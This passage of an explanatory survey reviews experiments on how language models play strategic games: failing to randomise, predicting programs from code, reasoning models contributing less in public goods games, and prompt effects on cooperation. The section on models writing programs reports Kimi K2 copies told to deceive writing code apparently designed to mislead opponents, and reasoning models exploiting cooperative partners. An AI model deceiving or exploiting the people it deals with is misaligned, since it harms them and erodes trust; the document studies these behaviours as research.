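An opponent who learns one copy's habits can also use them against other copies. Without the tool, two copies of the same model playing Row nearly always gave the same answer to the same prompt. An opponent therefore gains more from studying a widely used model than from studying a single human player with the same bias.

### Where the predictability comes from

Earlier models had the same problem as these six. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight of them to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability was 49 per cent, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to the maximum, which makes less probable text more likely, had almost no effect. In informal tests with two models, asking for code that generates the answer did give the right frequencies.

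Some models did worse when the same kind of problem looked less like a textbook game. In one prompt, a start-up must choose between a luxury and an affordable product while a dominant rival tries to match its choice. The start-up gets $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the two match. It can guarantee an average of $6 million by choosing luxury with 60 per cent probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead tried to outguess the rival. It reasoned that the rival would block affordable because that was the tempting choice, so the start-up should choose luxury. A rival able to follow the same reasoning would choose luxury too and leave the start-up with nothing.

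Yang and Zhang suspect that training is the cause, because developers reward models for finding the single correct answer to a question. West and Potts (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with aligned versions of the same models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and behave well. Each model played rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see how likely the model was to make each move and chose the best reply. Each model also played a hiding game in which the program searched the most likely of several hiding places. The table shows results for the larger Llama 3.1 models.

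| | Wins at rock-paper-scissors | Losses at rock-paper-scissors | Hides successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 34% | 49% | 76% |
| **Meta's aligned version** | 17% | 67% | 31% |
| **Perfect mixing** | 33% | 33% | 86% |

The base model was the least predictable, but it still lost more often than it won. How much alignment hurt a model's play depended on the method. A version trained only on examples of good answers lost 48 per cent of rounds at rock-paper-scissors, slightly fewer than the base model, but it also won fewer. The aligned models tended to become more predictable after a win or a tie, as people often do.

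More computing power can help a player avoid prediction if the player uses a pseudorandom generator, but these models mostly used their extra computation to find a reason for choosing one action. The opponent in West and Potts's experiment had an unusual advantage because it saw the model's probabilities before every move, whereas Foster's opponent needed only a sample of past answers.

### Predicting a program from its code

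Programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but only if the players can understand what they read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this ability in language models, using 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their test, called SPARC, a model read a program's code and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the program to check the prediction.

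The researchers tested twelve models: DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Kimi K2, Mistral Small, three versions of Qwen 2.5, three of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Mini and o4-mini. The best, o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. It was still right 84 per cent of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless characters, so helpful names such as "TitForTat" don't explain its success. Reasoning step by step helped every model they could test both with and without it, and raised Mistral Small's accuracy from 40 to 80 per cent.

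All the models were worse at classifying programs that make random choices. Part of the difficulty comes from the question itself. A program that defects at random in one round out of twenty has about a 60 per cent chance of cooperating for ten rounds in a row, so even a reader who understood the code perfectly would often be wrong about a single run. Private randomness limits what a partner can learn from code, just as it limits what Alice can learn from checking Bob's robot.

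A reader with 88 per cent accuracy still misjudges about one program in eight, and nobody had written these programs to fool a reader. Predicting how a program will behave against an unconditional cooperator is also much easier than predicting what two programs will do when each analyses the other.

Newer models can help settle such questions by proof. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens in every pairing of their eight programs. They wrote some of the proofs by hand and got the rest from an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models. The proof checker Lean verified each proof, so nobody has to take the agent's work on trust. But the eight programs are short and designed for analysis, unlike most of the code a company might use to negotiate.

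### When models write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, both copies wrote a strategy in words and turned it into code, and the two programs then played ten rounds. Before writing the next program, each copy could read its opponent's previous code and see the results. The programs could also read each other's current code while they played.

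The researchers told some copies to earn as much as possible, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the copies played a game on a grid in which each player collects coins of their own colour and loses two points whenever the opponent takes one.

Copies with the deceptive aim tried hardest to exploit their opponents, and they were the only ones that often wrote code that seemed designed to mislead, according to GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge. One wrote a program for the coin game that simulated a greedy opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves and picked the move with the best result. But the deceivers earned little more than their opponents. Copies of every kind generally earned most when paired with the honest ones, whose losses from exploitation were moderate.

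The researchers used these payoffs to calculate which aims would spread in a population where successful types become more common. In the coin game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest players and a population of deceptive players were both stable, so the result depended on the population's initial mix.

This is only weak evidence that reading code produced the cooperation. The programs analysed their opponents' code much less after the first stage, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and more like tit-for-tat. Each match lasted ten rounds, so ordinary retaliation could sustain much of the cooperation without access to code. A single-round game would be a better test, because a program could respond to its opponent only by reading its code.

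### Does thinking longer make models selfish?

The experiments on uncalculating cooperation found that people trust those who help without first working out the cost. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) asked whether models become less generous when they calculate. In their public goods game, four players each have 100 points and choose whether to keep them or put them in a common pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 200. But contributors get back only 50 of their own 100 points, so a player always ends with more by keeping them.

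GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly. When it had to reason in five or six steps, its contribution rate fell by about 60 per cent, and with fifteen steps the rate was 33 per cent. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

The researchers then compared four pairs of models. Their prisoner's dilemma used the payoffs from earlier sections, multiplied by 100. Each figure is the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials.

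| Models | Prisoner's dilemma, without reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, with reasoning | Public goods, without reasoning | Public goods, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking** | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3 and R1** | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on** | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

The large difference between the first two rows may not come from reasoning alone, because GPT-4o and o1 are different models and their training may differ in other ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet offers a cleaner comparison because it is a single model with an extended thinking setting, and turning that setting on had only a small effect. The step-by-step test with GPT-4o also used a single model, but GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps. In one example the last step included ensuring self-interest, so following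 the list involved more than thinking for longer.

Groups of four also played the public goods game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned more than five times as much as all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by taking advantage of their contributions, but GPT-4o then contributed less. The more o1 players a group had, the less it earned in total.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds, and in each round they could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. On average, Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens and GPT-4o 13.7, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

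One of their comparisons doesn't fit the claim that reasoning makes models contribute less. As they raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, but its total earnings fell from 660 to 644 to 554. The copies that reasoned most also punished more relative to how often they rewarded. Each punishment token takes three tokens from its target and one from the punisher, so this probably explains part of the fall in earnings. Earnings varied widely between runs, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

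### Newer models and contrary results

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found no general decline in cooperation among newer reasoning models. They had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Three older models without extended reasoning cooperated in 43 to 57 per cent of rounds, and three newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated in 52 to 57 per cent. The newer models adjusted more to how their partners played, cooperating 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones.

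The researchers included a control game in which a player always does better by cooperating. The newer models cooperated every time, but the older ones cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, often because they were trying to match their partner. The older models' choices are therefore a poor guide to what they would do if they understood the incentives, and some of their generosity in other experiments may not have come from thinking through the game.

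De Melo and colleagues warn that the newer models also differ from the older ones in training, size and safety measures. The newer models also had to explain every decision, while the older ones did so only in separate runs.

Affonso's experiment, which covers 25 models and 38 games, suggests that who built a model affects how often it cooperates more than how well it reasons does. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell from 50 to 1.5 per cent across successive small OpenAI models, but rose from 8 to 57 per cent across Google's Flash models. Extended thinking made little difference in models tested both with and without it. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 and 39.8 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without thinking and 26.5 per cent with it.

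Not all of these figures are comparable, because many of the newest models faced only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the others also played each other. A model that reciprocates will cooperate less when its opponents are less cooperative. Differences in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's result, though, since it cooperated only 2 per cent of the time even when its opponent had just cooperated.

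The models differ in whether they defect in a known last round, as a player who cares only about points should. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round 10. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners in the last round, Claude 4.6 Sonnet never did, and Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and displayed emotions. Much like the people in Selten and Stoecker's experiment, even the models that defect in the last round don't follow backward induction all the way to defecting in the first.

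Limiting memory has no simple effect either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) claims in its subtitle that longer recall erodes cooperation, but in its tests Llama 3.3 70B, with reasoning off, cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma whether it saw none of the past rounds or the last 80. In another game, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100 per cent of the time with no history, 0.2 per cent with one round, 99 per cent with three and never with five. These swings look more like sensitivity to the prompt than strategic use of memory.

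### How much the prompt decides

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) show how far instructions can change a model's play. Their agents, which used Google's Gemini Pro, bid for shares of a resource. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, then in equilibrium each bids 0.5, gets half the resource and gains 0.5. If both bid only 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.9.

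The agents moved to the equilibrium when they were prompted to maximise their gain in the current round and ignore the future. In another game, with a similar prompt to maximise their total over several rounds, they changed their choices slowly and cautiously. They reached the cooperative result in the bidding game under a third prompt. It contained an explanation that everyone would gain by lowering their bids together, and instructions to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones.

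Yao and colleagues conclude that the agents tend to cooperate if they have the opportunity. But the third prompt contained most of the strategy, so the experiment shows that the agents could carry out a cooperative plan, not that they would have found one on their own. In larger groups, the agents came close to the best joint result only if they could see each other's individual bids rather than just the total.

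Some of the disagreement about reasoning also comes from how the games were framed. Li and Shirado's main tests were single decisions, in which defecting is the best response for anyone who wants points. De Melo and colleagues' models were told they would meet the same partner for 20 rounds, so cooperating with a generous partner could earn them more. A player who reasons well should behave differently in the two cases. This doesn't fully justify how the early reasoning models played, because they also earned less in repeated games where they could have done better by cooperating.

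### What a model's choices can and can't reveal

Foster's measure of predictability doesn't depend on why a model answers as it does. If an opponent can use one set of the model's answers to profit against another set, the model is exploitable in that game. It is less certain that the result applies to models with other tools and instructions, or to opponents who must learn while the model adapts.

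Cooperation is harder to interpret. Li and Shirado stated the payoffs in their prompts but didn't tell the models to maximise them, and no model received any money. A model that cooperates in the last round may value fairness, may be copying the way people usually answer, or may have failed to apply backward induction. Affonso notes that the Claude models mention fairness in their reasoning, but can't rule out that they failed to apply backward induction. De Melo and colleagues add that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision.

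The models' training data also includes descriptions of many of these games. When Row's largest prize was $400 and the smallest $100, the name Goeree or Holt appeared in Gemini's recorded reasoning in 42 per cent of its replies as Row. A program that looks like tit-for-tat may likewise come from the many descriptions of that strategy in a model's training data rather than from any analysis of the opponent. Testing models on unfamiliar games with the same incentives would help to distinguish recall from analysis.

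Most of these experiments also don't test the theory that a limited player gains leverage or trust because others know about the limit and respond to it. Li and Shirado's models weren't told whether their partners were reasoning models, so the results show how thinking changes a player's own choices, not how others treat a player known to think less. A direct test would keep one player's model and payoffs fixed, tell its partner truthfully whether that player's extended thinking was on or off, and measure whether the partner behaved differently.
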